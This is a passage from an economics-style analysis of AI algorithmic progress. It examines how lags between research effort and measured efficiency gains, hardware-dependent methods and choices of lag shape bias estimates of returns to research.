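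To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so efficiency grew roughly sixfold a year. Economists calculate productivity growth in the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

Efficiency is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in the other terms. If the estimate of a model's training compute is twice the true figure, the model looks half as efficient as it is. Such errors have become more of a problem because laboratories have disclosed little about training compute since 2024. The choice of k matters even more. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20-fold a year.

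The remainder also includes progress made elsewhere. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the language model BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT. The whole gain is also dated to the small model, although much of the research went into the large one.

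### Why the series moves in steps

Only a few models set a new record, so a frontier series stays flat for months and then jumps. If a laboratory releases a model in June, a method that was ready the previous summer and one finished in February both get June as their date.

Measuring progress between two models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, per year, and doubts that the figure reflects real progress. The two companies had different methods and release schedules, and the month measures only the time between their launches.

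Other steps reflect real jumps in efficiency. The chess engine Stockfish is updated frequently, so its jump in efficiency in 2020 cannot be explained by long gaps between versions. Erdil and colleagues attribute it to the introduction of neural networks. Fitting a trend line through several releases removes the effects of release timing, but it also smooths away real jumps like this one. Either way, the data cannot distinguish between lags that differ by less than the usual gap between record-setting models.

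### Gains that wait for hardware

Besides the errors that come from the records, a gain can be late because computers are not yet large enough for it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training language models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each method needed to reach the same prediction error.

They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017. At small scale, all the changes together saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, which overstates the total gain.

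They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The part of the prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^(−0.093) for the Transformer and compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's compute saving grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The measured saving rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and the saving for the training runs of 2017 is 77-fold according to the fitted curves. Early and modern Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

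Compute-optimal scaling, the rule from 2022 for balancing model size and text, also saves more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from published formulas, on the assumption that developers had followed the previous rule until then. For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimate the following savings compared with an LSTM:

| Change | Compute saved |
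|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and compute-optimal scaling account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain. At a scale of only 10¹⁶ operations, the same research might have produced a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law (the doubling of chip performance every two years).

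The direction of this result is better supported than its size. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Developers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers, and large LSTMs might have performed better with the same effort.

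Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same estimates to compare progress with and without growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as frontier compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. The true difference may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts layers. Forethought cites two studies in which that saving grows with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰.

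### How a wait for hardware resembles a research lag

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years because training runs used increasingly large computers. Someone who compares the efficiency gains of 2023 with past research effort could mistake this extra gain for a six-year lag in the effect of the 2017 research, while someone who assumes no lag would wrongly credit it to the researchers of 2023.

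The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers because the models remain twice as efficient at every size.

An extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues makes the timing easier to see. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where T is training compute, so that dividing C by T gives efficiency. They contrast it with

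C = min(A, T) × T

Here better methods raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 10 when a breakthrough raises A to 100, and compute then triples every year.

| Years after the breakthrough | A | T | C | Measured efficiency, C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 900 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 8,100 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 270 | 27,000 | 100 |

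The research is finished in year 0, but measured efficiency does not change at first and then takes a little over two years to catch up. In the data, this delay looks just like a research lag, but its length depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew tenfold a year, the wait would last one year. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency would stay at 10 forever, whereas a lag caused by testing and training would still end. A lag fitted to years of fast compute growth is therefore a poor guide to years of slow growth.

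Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence against C = A × T as conclusive. That seems fair for the small-scale comparison between LSTMs and Transformers, but less so for the size of the effect in today's largest models. Another possible explanation they offer for the pattern is that laboratories expected to have more compute, so they looked for methods that would use it well. If the supply of compute were fixed, laboratories might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent, and past waits for hardware would then be of little use in predicting the future.

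Sources also disagree on whether *discovery* has to wait for hardware. Forethought argues that good methods are easier to recognise in larger runs, where their advantage is clearer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the article also appeared, objected that the three largest advances it identifies were all first developed at tiny scale. The Transformer fits this objection, since the original models took little compute to train. Hardware seems to have delayed its full benefit much more than its discovery.

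### First achievement and cheaper reproduction

Efficiency measurements often depend on models that came long after the first one to reach the same level of capability. AlexNet set a new standard in image recognition in 2012, and by 2019 other models could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute. AlexNet's result followed from earlier research on training deep networks, and the compute saving also reflects the seven years of work after it.

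The two kinds of progress lag research by different amounts. Developers who reproduce a result already know it is possible and may be able to train on the first model's outputs. Their runs are also smaller, which shortens training. But they may have little reason to build a model that uses less compute to match an old level of capability, so an efficiency gain can be available for years before anyone demonstrates it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers from such comparisons that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year, but the five-year gap between these two models does not show when in those years the gains became available.

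Ho and colleagues get different rates depending on which models they follow. Efficiency grew about sixfold a year among models that set capability records, and about ninefold among those with the highest b at each date, which can include small models that never held a record. The estimated rate also depends on the chosen level of capability. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that it could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. An efficiency series should use either first achievements or reproductions throughout, because switching between them changes both the rate and the lag.

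### Moving the dates to a common event

For pretraining methods, the start of the main training run is a useful common date because the laboratory has settled most of the recipe by then. The table uses this date for a hypothetical laboratory that does a burst of research in July 2024 and starts its training run in January 2025. All the corrections in the table are assumptions.

| Observation | Date in the data | Correction | Corrected date | Apparent lag to release |
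|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | January 2024 | Chips run 6 months after payment | July 2024 | 17 months |
| Headcount | April 2024 | New staff need 3 months to become productive | July 2024 | 14 months |
| Experimental compute | July 2024 | None | July 2024 | 11 months |
| Paper authors | March 2025 | Papers appear 8 months after the work | July 2024 | 3 months |
| Model release | June 2025 | Training takes 3 months, post-training and tests 2 | January 2025 | n/a |
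| Entry in a capability index | July 2025 | Scores take another month to collect | January 2025 | n/a |

Without corrections, the same research appears to take from 3 to 17 months to reach a released model. After correction, every effort series gives a lag of 6 months from research to the start of training. Release comes 5 months after that, for a total of 11 months, which is the same lag that experimental compute gives without correction.

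Real series will not agree this closely, and the differences that remain after correction roughly show how far off the assumptions are. For a post-training method, the equivalent common event is the start of post-training, here April 2025. Moving dates cannot correct for a gain that was delayed until larger computers were available, because that delay depends on how fast compute grew.

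## What wrong timing does to the estimate

With the data available, it is easy to get the timing wrong by a few months, or even by more than a year. If effort was growing steadily, any lag gives the right estimate of r. If the growth of effort was speeding up or slowing down, a wrong lag can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

A single fixed lag is the simplest case to analyse, but the gains from research are usually spread over time. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), for instance, cites a 1979 survey by the economist Zvi Griliches in which the effect of firms' research on productivity builds up and then fades.

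### Why steady growth hides the lag

With a pipeline lag of L years, the law of motion becomes

growth of A = θ × A(t)^(−β) × I(t − L)^λ

The lag applies only to effort. Efficiency is measured at the current date because the difficulty of further progress depends on the level already reached. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) also applies the lag only to effort in a model of AI systems that do AI research.

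Suppose effort has always grown at a constant rate g. Effort L years ago was then I(t) × e^(−gL), so

I(t − L)^λ = e^(−λgL) × I(t)^λ

Substituting this into the law of motion gives

growth of A = [θ × e^(−λgL)] × A(t)^(−β) × I(t)^λ

This is the original equation with a smaller constant in place of θ. The exponents λ and β are unchanged, so under balanced growth r still equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. With λ at 0.5, effort growing at 0.7 a year and a lag of one year, the factor e^(−λgL) is about 0.70, so ignoring the lag makes the estimate of θ about 30 per cent too low but does not affect the estimate of r.

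The same algebra shows why nobody can detect the lag in such data. A short lag with a small θ and a long lag with a large θ produce identical series, however many years the data cover. On a logarithmic chart, effort and efficiency are both straight lines, and moving a straight line to the right looks the same as moving it down. Only periods when effort departed from its trend can provide information about L.

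The size of the underestimate of θ also depends on g, so it can mislead when effort growth changes. If effort growth rises from 0.7 to 1.1 a year, the factor falls from 0.70 to 0.58 once efficiency has settled into its new growth rate. An analyst who assumes no lag would then see their estimate of θ fall by 18 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that research had become less productive.

### The gradual response

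Taking logarithms and differentiating as before, now with effort dated L years earlier, gives

rate of change of ln(growth of A) = λ × (growth of I at t − L) − β × (growth of A at t)

When the growth rate of effort changes, efficiency growth therefore moves gradually towards r times the new rate, even if L is zero.

If effort grows at a constant rate g after the change, the equation has an exact solution. Write x for the growth rate of efficiency, x₀ for its value when the response begins and x* for the final value, r × g. Then, t years into the response,

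1/x = 1/x* + (1/x₀ − 1/x*) × e^(−λgt)

The gap between 1/x and its final value halves every ln 2 / (λg) years. With λ at 0.5 and g at 1.1, that is about 15 months. With λ at 1, the halving time is half as long, even if β is also 1, which keeps r the same. This fits Erdil and colleagues' result that, if effort rises continuously, the growth-ratio estimate becomes exact as λ gets very large.

The response is much slower in the field for which economists developed the method. US research inputs grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 in the data that Erdil and colleagues use. At that rate, the gap takes more than 13 years to halve if λ is 1. The gap closes faster in AI because research effort grows faster, but a delay of a year or more still matters when the growth of effort can change within a year.

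How fast AI adjusts is uncertain because λ is uncertain. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 1.41, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.29 to 6.02. Given how fast the number of authors in that field grew, this interval implies a halving time between about two months and nearly four years.

### Which way the error goes

Rearranging the equation for the gradual response gives

growth of A = r × (growth of I at t − L) − (1/β) × rate of change of ln(growth of A)

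Suppose the growth rate of effort has been rising from a balanced path. Effort grew more slowly L years ago than it does now, so the first term is smaller than r times the current growth rate of effort. Efficiency growth is also rising, so the second term reduces the result further. Dividing the current growth rate of efficiency by that of effort therefore gives an estimate below r. If the growth rate of effort has been falling instead, both effects reverse and the estimate is too high.

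For slow changes there is a useful approximation. If the growth rate of effort, now g, rises by a small amount q each year, the growth ratio without a lag correction is roughly

r × [1 − (q/g) × (L + 1/(λg))]

The delays from the pipeline lag and the gradual response add together. With g at 1, λ at 0.5 and a pipeline lag of one year, the total delay is three years, two of them from the gradual response. If effort growth rises by 0.05 a year, this delay makes the growth ratio about 15 per cent too low. Shifting the dates by the one-year pipeline lag removes only a third of the error.

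If the analyst assumes a lag of M years, the L in the formula becomes L − M. Assuming too long a lag therefore raises the estimate when effort is accelerating and lowers it when effort is slowing, the opposite of ignoring the lag. This error can offset the one caused by the gradual response. In the example, assuming a three-year lag would make the growth ratio roughly right, even though the pipeline lag is only one year. But the match depends on λ and on how fast effort is growing, so a three-year lag would not be reliable for other periods.

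### A worked example

In this example, a field has a true r of 1, λ and β both equal to 0.5, and a pipeline lag of one year. Effort and efficiency have both been growing at 0.7 a year for a long time. Effort growth then rises to 1.1 a year and stays there. The table shows what an analyst would calculate from each year's average growth rates under three assumptions about the lag.

| Year after the change | Growth of effort | Growth of efficiency | Ratio with no lag | Ratio with a one-year lag | Ratio with a two-year lag |
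|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first year, none of the extra research has reached the efficiency data. Efficiency still grows at 0.7, and dividing that by the new growth rate of effort, 1.1, gives 0.64. An analyst who ignores the lag would conclude that returns are well below 1 and that a research process run entirely by AI would slow down.

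Using the correct lag fixes the first year's ratio, because it then compares old effort with the gains that effort produced. The second year's ratio is still too low, at 0.70, because effort a year earlier was growing at 1.1 but efficiency grows by only 0.766 on average. From the third year on, all three lags give the same ratio, since effort has grown at 1.1 throughout every window. The remaining shortfall comes entirely from the gradual response.

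Accumulated research explains the second-year figure. If efficiency started from a very low level, A^β is proportional to the sum of all past I^λ that has had time to affect efficiency. On the old path, this sum grew by 42 per cent a year. Once effort has grown at the new rate for long enough, the sum will grow by 73 per cent a year. In the first year of the response it grows by only 47 per cent, because most of it still comes from research done before the change. Since β is 0.5, efficiency is multiplied by 1.47 squared, or about 2.15, which has a logarithm of 0.766.

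Averaging over more years helps less than one might hope. With the correct lag, averaging over the first five years of the response gives a ratio of 0.85. A ten-year window with five years on each side of the change gives 0.87 even without a lag correction, because it includes years when the field was still in balance.

The error also depends on λ. If λ and β were both 1, the second-year ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.70. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three fields of AI and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which implies an r of about 1.39. After the same change in effort, the growth ratio without a lag would be 0.88 in the first year, which is below 1 although the implied r is above 1, and 1.08 in the second. Chan and colleagues give several reasons the true r could differ from existing estimates, including the choice of efficiency measure and the use of author counts,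 but they do not discuss the timing of effort against gains.

### Recovering the true value

The full equation recovers an r of 1 because it accounts for the rise in efficiency growth during the year. Averaged over a year, it becomes

change in ln(growth of A) = λ × (average growth of effort a year earlier) − β × (average growth of A)

In the first year after the change, efficiency growth stays at 0.7, so

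0 = 0.7λ − 0.7β

In the second year, it rises from 0.700 to 0.827. The change in its logarithm is 0.167, so

0.167 = 1.1λ − 0.766β

The first equation requires λ and β to be equal. Substituting this into the second gives 0.5 for both, so r is 1. The growth-ratio estimate for the second year is wrong because it treats the 0.167 as zero.

This works only with the right lag. Assuming no lag changes the growth of effort in the first equation from 0.7 to 1.1. The two equations then give about −1.6 for λ and −2.5 for β, which would mean that more research slows progress. Their ratio, r, is still a plausible-looking 0.64, so checking r without the exponents could miss the error.

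Real data are much noisier. If the measured growth rates at the start and end of the second year are each off by 10 per cent in opposite directions, the change in the logarithm is off by about 0.2, more than the 0.167 change used to identify λ. Erdil and colleagues avoid differences between growth rates by fitting the integrated equation to levels of efficiency. Even without noise, they need efficiency measurements from at least four dates to estimate θ, λ and β, and an unknown lag adds another parameter. For a chess engine, the growth ratio is nearly three times the value from their full fit.

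Cunningham and colleagues point out that the growth ratio is exact only under balanced growth, and approximately right when efficiency growth is roughly constant. With a pipeline lag, the effort data also need to have been steady for at least as long as the lag. In the first year of the example, efficiency growth is constant, but the ratio is 36 per cent too low because the change in effort has not yet reached the efficiency data. In their 2026 calibration, they justify leaving out the recent surge in AI coding partly by noting that their efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

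### When effort slows down

Reversing the example gives estimates that are too high. Suppose effort growth falls from 1.1 to 0.7 a year, with the same parameters and the same one-year lag. In the first year, efficiency still grows at 1.1, so the growth ratio is 1.57. In the second year, efficiency grows at about 1.01 and the ratio is 1.45, whether or not the analyst corrects for the lag. The gap in 1/x now takes about two years to halve, rather than 15 months, because the speed of adjustment depends on the new, lower growth rate of effort.

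The timing matters for forecasts of how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the law of motion to this question. In one of its results, the growth of AI capability is proportional to the growth of compute at the same moment, which implies that efficiency growth slows as soon as compute growth does. With a pipeline lag and a gradual response, efficiency growth would slow later. An analyst who looked only at the first year or two of data after the compute slowdown might underestimate how much progress depends on compute, and might also estimate an r well above 1.

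### Separate estimates of λ and β

With enough data, researchers can estimate λ and β separately by linear regression. Taking logarithms of the lagged law of motion gives

ln(growth of A) = ln θ − β × ln A(t) + λ × ln I(t − L)

Erdil and colleagues use a version of this equation without a lag, in which efficiency growth over a short period depends on the starting level of efficiency and the average effort during the period. Like the growth ratio, it cannot separate λ from β if effort and efficiency both grow steadily. In US data, the logarithms of research and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 annual observations only about as informative as three for separating the exponents.

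The estimate therefore separates λ from β mostly by using short-lived changes in effort, such as a year in which a laboratory had unusually many chips for experiments. A wrong lag also affects these changes most. A steady trend looks the same after a shift of a year, but the shift pairs a one-year burst of effort with a year of ordinary gains, and pairs the gains from that burst with a year of ordinary effort.

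A calculation with ten years of hypothetical annual data shows the effect. The field has the same parameters as before, and both series have an underlying growth rate of 0.7. Effort is twice its trend level in years 4 and 5, then returns to trend. The extra gains arrive in years 5 and 6.

| Regression | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one-year lag | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| No lag | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
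| No lag, after subtracting the underlying trends | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Ignoring the lag cuts the estimate of λ by about half, because effort and efficiency growth are both high only in year 5. In year 4 effort is high but growth is normal, and in year 6 effort is back to normal while growth is still high.

Year 6 also distorts β. Efficiency starts that year above its trend because of the extra gains in year 5, and it is still growing unusually fast because of the effort in year 5. The regression matches this growth with the effort of year 6, which is ordinary. Fast growth then appears alongside high efficiency and ordinary effort, which makes diminishing returns look weaker than they are. The wrong timing affects β because A already reflects past effort, so it is not independent of the effort assigned to the wrong year.

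In the second row of the table, the two errors almost cancel in the ratio. Effort and efficiency both trend strongly upward, but the growth rate of efficiency has no trend, so the fitted terms for effort and efficiency have to offset each other over the ten years. That keeps r close to the long-run growth ratio. Subtracting the trends removes this constraint, and r falls to 0.80. Even when r is nearly right, estimating λ at half its true value is a problem for projections, because the response to a change in effort then looks about half as fast as it is.

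### When the usual direction fails

A wrong lag does not always pull the estimate of λ towards zero. In the simplest case, with no trend and no effect of past efficiency, the regression gives λ multiplied by the correlation between effort in one year and effort L years earlier, again measured as deviations from the average. If changes in effort last for several years, this correlation is close to 1 and the error is small, but if they disappear before the gains arrive, the correlation and the estimate are both close to zero.

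The correlation can also be negative. Suppose a laboratory alternates between years when it has plenty of chips for experiments and years when it uses most of them for a large training run. If the true lag is one year, efficiency gains are small in the years with many experiments, because they result from the few experiments run the year before. A regression without a lag would give λ roughly the right size but the wrong sign.

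Another condition, that effort does not respond to progress, probably fails, because a successful model brings in money and makes the field look more promising. If investment rises in the same year as efficiency, a regression without a lag will show a positive relationship even if the new spending has not produced anything yet, which can make the estimate of λ too high. Erdil and colleagues note more generally that their own estimates could be too high or too low because people put more effort into research that looks promising.

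*On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) tests methods for measuring how much firms learn from one another. In its simulations, regressions that omit a firm's own past productivity give biased estimates of this learning, and the bias does not disappear in larger samples. According to the paper, such regressions can show learning between firms when the real cause is that each firm's productivity depends on its own past. Estimates for AI research face a similar problem. Efficiency also depends on its own history, and a regression that gets this history wrong can attribute its effects to something else.

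## Choosing the shape of the lag

The calculations above use a single delay for all research, but the delay varies between projects. A better optimiser setting may be ready for the next training run, while a new network design may need years of engineering, as mixture-of-experts layers did.

Suppose half the gain from a month's research arrives after 6 months and the other half after 18. The average delay is 12 months, but an analyst who shifts the effort series by that average will look for the whole gain in month 12, when none of it arrives. A *distributed lag* avoids this by letting each month's research contribute to gains at several later dates.

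### Effective effort as a weighted sum

With a distributed lag, the effective effort at time t is

E(t) = w₀ × I(t) + w₁ × I(t − 1) + … + w_K × I(t − K)

The weight w_k is the share of the effect that arrives k months after the research, and K is the longest delay. The weights add to one. E(t) then takes the place of I(t) in the law of motion. The mean lag is the average delay under these weights:

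mean lag = 1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ + … + K × w_K

In the example, w₆ and w₁₈ are both 0.5 and all other weights are zero.

Agricultural economists use the same sum to turn past research spending into a stock of knowledge, and Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013) gives a version in which the weights also add to one. Without this restriction, an analyst could double every weight, shrink θ to match and get identical predictions. The restriction also makes E equal I whenever effort has been constant for longer than K months.

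Some regressions average the logarithms of past effort instead, which keeps the equation linear. But this has the odd implication that a single month without research would reduce effective effort to zero, however much research was done in the months around it.

### Ways to set the weights

With monthly data and delays of up to two years, there are 25 weights, far too many to estimate from a few record-setting models a year. Most lag shapes therefore use a few parameters to calculate all the weights. The parameter counts below exclude θ, λ and β, which are in every version.

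| Shape | Weight at delay k | Mean lag | Free parameters | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | 1 at k = L, otherwise 0 | L | 1 | The whole effect arrives in one month |
| Geometric (Koyck) | (1 − ρ) × ρ^k | ρ / (1 − ρ) | 1 | The largest weight is at delay zero |
| Polynomial (Almon) | a₀ + a₁k + … + a_p k^p, up to k = K | Sum of k × w_k | p, plus the choice of K | Some weights turn negative |
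| Gamma | Proportional to k^(a−1) × e^(−k/s) | About a × s | 2 | Short data cannot pin down the long tail |
| Trapezoidal | Zero until b, rises to c, level to d, falls to zero at e | (b + e) / 2 if symmetrical | 4 | The corners are usually guesses |
| Unrestricted | Any value | Sum of k × w_k | K | Weights swing wildly between neighbouring months |
| Knowledge stock | (1 − δ)^k, before rescaling | (1 − δ) / δ | 1 | Same as geometric, and easy to accumulate twice |

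In the *geometric* lag, which the economist Leendert Koyck made popular, each weight is a fixed fraction ρ of the one before. It is convenient because it needs only the previous value of effective effort:

E(t) = (1 − ρ) × I(t) + ρ × E(t − 1)

The weakness of geometric weights is that they give research its largest effect in the month when it takes place. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, consider this implausible even for the most applied industrial research. They say the pattern fits a car, which is at its best when new, while research is more like an orchard, which takes years to bear fruit and then bears it for a long time. Regressions with geometric weights also tend to use the previous period's outcome as a substitute for all earlier effort. The coefficient on that outcome then picks up anything else that persists, which in AI includes the gradual response.

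A *polynomial* lag, developed by the economist Shirley Almon, makes the weights follow a smooth curve. A quadratic curve needs only three coefficients for all 25 weights, but it can dip below zero, which would mean that more research two years ago makes models less efficient today. Researchers often prevent this by forcing the curve to zero just outside both ends of the range. The curve is then symmetrical, so its mean lag is always half the longest delay the analyst allows (K/2), regardless of the data.

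*Gamma* weights can rise to a peak before they fall. For example, if a is 3 and s is 4 months, the mean lag is about 12 months and the weights peak at 8 months. If a is 1, the formula gives the geometric lag. Including a waiting period before the first effect adds one more parameter. *Trapezoidal* weights have a similar shape made of straight lines.

*Unrestricted* weights let the data alone determine the shape of the lag, but they fail badly when effort follows a trend. Suppose effort triples every year and the analyst wants separate weights for this year and last year. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.8 and −0.4, or 0.2 and 1.4 all give effective effort equal to two thirds of the current level. All three pairs therefore fit the data equally well, and a little noise determines which one the regression produces.

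Griliches recommended in 1979 that researchers choose the lag's shape from prior knowledge, which he described as "a moderation of our demands on the data". Alston and colleagues accept that some assumptions of this kind are inevitable, but they criticize most studies for never testing them.

### Knowledge stocks and depreciation

Studies of industrial research usually write the lag as a stock of knowledge:

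S(t) = (1 − δ) × S(t − 1) + I(t)

In each period, the stock loses a share δ, the *depreciation rate*, and gains the current effort. Expanding the earlier stocks gives current and past effort weights of 1, 1 − δ, (1 − δ)² and so on, so this is the geometric lag with ρ = 1 − δ, multiplied by 1/δ. A common choice of δ is 15 per cent a year, which gives a mean lag of 5.7 years. But the current year gets the largest weight, and after five years research has less than half of its initial effect. Alston and colleagues object that many projects take at least five years to have any effect.

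There is little agreement on δ, with five industry-level studies giving rates from −11 to 52 per cent a year. Some of the confusion is over what is losing value. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated how fast a firm's *revenue* from an invention declines, using patent renewals from the 1930s in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Owners who must pay a yearly fee will stop renewing a patent when it earns less than the fee, so the share of patents renewed at each age shows how quickly revenues fall. The estimated decline is 25 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 18 to 36.

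That figure would be far too high for algorithmic efficiency. Revenue falls because rivals copy an invention or replace it with something better, and neither makes the knowledge disappear. When a rival copies a laboratory's training method, the laboratory loses its advantage but the field becomes more efficient. Bitzer and Stephan (2002), in *A Schumpeter-inspired Approach to the Construction of R&D Capital Stocks*, propose a stock in which new knowledge destroys part of the old by displacing it. This fits the way a new optimiser makes an old one obsolete, but the efficiency gain from the old one remains, since the new one starts from that level. So δ should be close to zero for A.

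The law of motion already accumulates past research in A^β, so replacing I with the stock S in the growth equation accumulates the same research twice. With λ at 1, constant effort and no depreciation, A^β would then grow with the square of time, as if the laboratory had kept hiring. The growth equation needs a weighted average of recent effort, while a stock belongs in an equation for the level of efficiency.

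### The response to a sudden doubling of effort

Two lags with the same mean can look very different in the first year. Suppose a laboratory has kept its effort constant for years, then doubles it in month 0 and keeps it there. The table shows how much of the extra effort has entered effective effort under three lags, each with a mean of 12 months. The lag in the last column is a six-month delay followed by geometric weights with a mean of another six months.

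| Months after the doubling | Fixed lag | Geometric lag | Six-month gap, then geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 43% | 14% |
| 9 | 0% | 55% | 46% |
| 12 | 100% | 65% | 66% |
| 24 | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| 36 | 100% | 95% | 99% |

With λ at 0.5, and leaving aside the gradual response, efficiency growth under the fixed lag is unchanged for a year and then jumps by 41 per cent. Under the geometric lag, it is already 20 per cent higher after six months, but only 28 per cent higher after twelve. If the lag is geometric, then, gains six months after a surge in research don't imply that the mean lag is much shorter than a year.

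The shape of the lag matters mainly in the first year or two. In the first year, the geometric lag delivers the equivalent of 4.6 months of the extra effort, while the fixed lag delivers none. By the end of the second year, the geometric lag's lead is down to 1.8 months. It keeps shrinking because the long-run loss depends on the mean lag, and is exactly 12 months of extra effort in both cases.

If effort triples every year, recent months contain so much more research than earlier ones that they dominate the weighted sum. Under the geometric lag with a mean of 12 months, the research behind this month's gains is on average only a little over five months old, compared with 12 months under the fixed lag. The choice of lag doesn't affect the growth ratio while effort keeps tripling every year, because no lag affects it under balanced growth. But if the growth rate of effort is slowly rising,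 the part of the error that comes from the pipeline lag depends on the average age of the research, so it is less than half as large under the geometric lag.

### A shape for AI data

For monthly or quarterly data on AI, the gap followed by geometric weights seems the best compromise:

w_k = (1 − ρ) × ρ^(k − G) for k ≥ G, and zero before that

The shifted geometric lag has two parameters, the gap G and the fraction ρ, and its mean is G + ρ/(1 − ρ). The gap covers the main training run and the release, which no pretraining idea can skip and which together take at least three months and often more than six. For post-training methods, the gap might be only a month or two. The geometric part covers the time that varies from idea to idea, such as testing, engineering and waiting for the next recipe.

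The right gap depends on how the data are dated. If the efficiency series dates each gain to the start of the main training run, most of the gap disappears and a plain geometric lag becomes defensible. Annual data have a similar effect, because some post-training research produces gains in the same year it is done.

Gamma weights would work about as well. Efficiency data that jump with each big release cannot be used to distinguish a smooth hump from a gap with a tail, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Polynomial and unrestricted weights would need long, frequent series in which effort rises and falls irregularly, and no laboratory has published one. The fixed shift is still worth running as a check. If r barely changes when the fixed shift replaces the preferred shape at the same mean, the result does not depend much on the shape.

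In agriculture, at least, the estimated returns to research have sometimes been insensitive to the shape of the lag. *Total Factor Productivity Growth and Agricultural Research* reports that a 1980 study of US farming tried a range of lag shapes and got broadly the same coefficient on research from all of them. This is reassuring for estimates of r, but less so for forecasts of when the gains will arrive.

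### Lags in other kinds of research

Estimates of the lag in other fields range from about a year to several decades. Much of the spread arises because the studies measure the lag between different events.

The shortest lags come from industrial projects. Pakes and Schankerman measured the average time between spending a dollar on research and the first revenue from it by adding the time to complete a project to the time from completion to market. Data on 49 commercial innovations give totals of 1.2 years for electronics, 1.7 for chemicals and 2.4 for machinery. A survey of about 36 firms with long research experience gives 2.2 to 2.6 years. Pakes and Schankerman settle on a range of 1.2 to 2.5 years.

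They measure the lag from when the average dollar is spent. Firms spend a large part of a project's money in its later stages, so this lag is much shorter than one measured from the start of work on the idea. The same is probably true in AI, where small experiments are cheap and tests at larger scale are expensive. The range of nine months to two years for pretraining methods starts when work on the idea begins, so the lag in the law of motion, which runs from when the effort is made, should be somewhat shorter.

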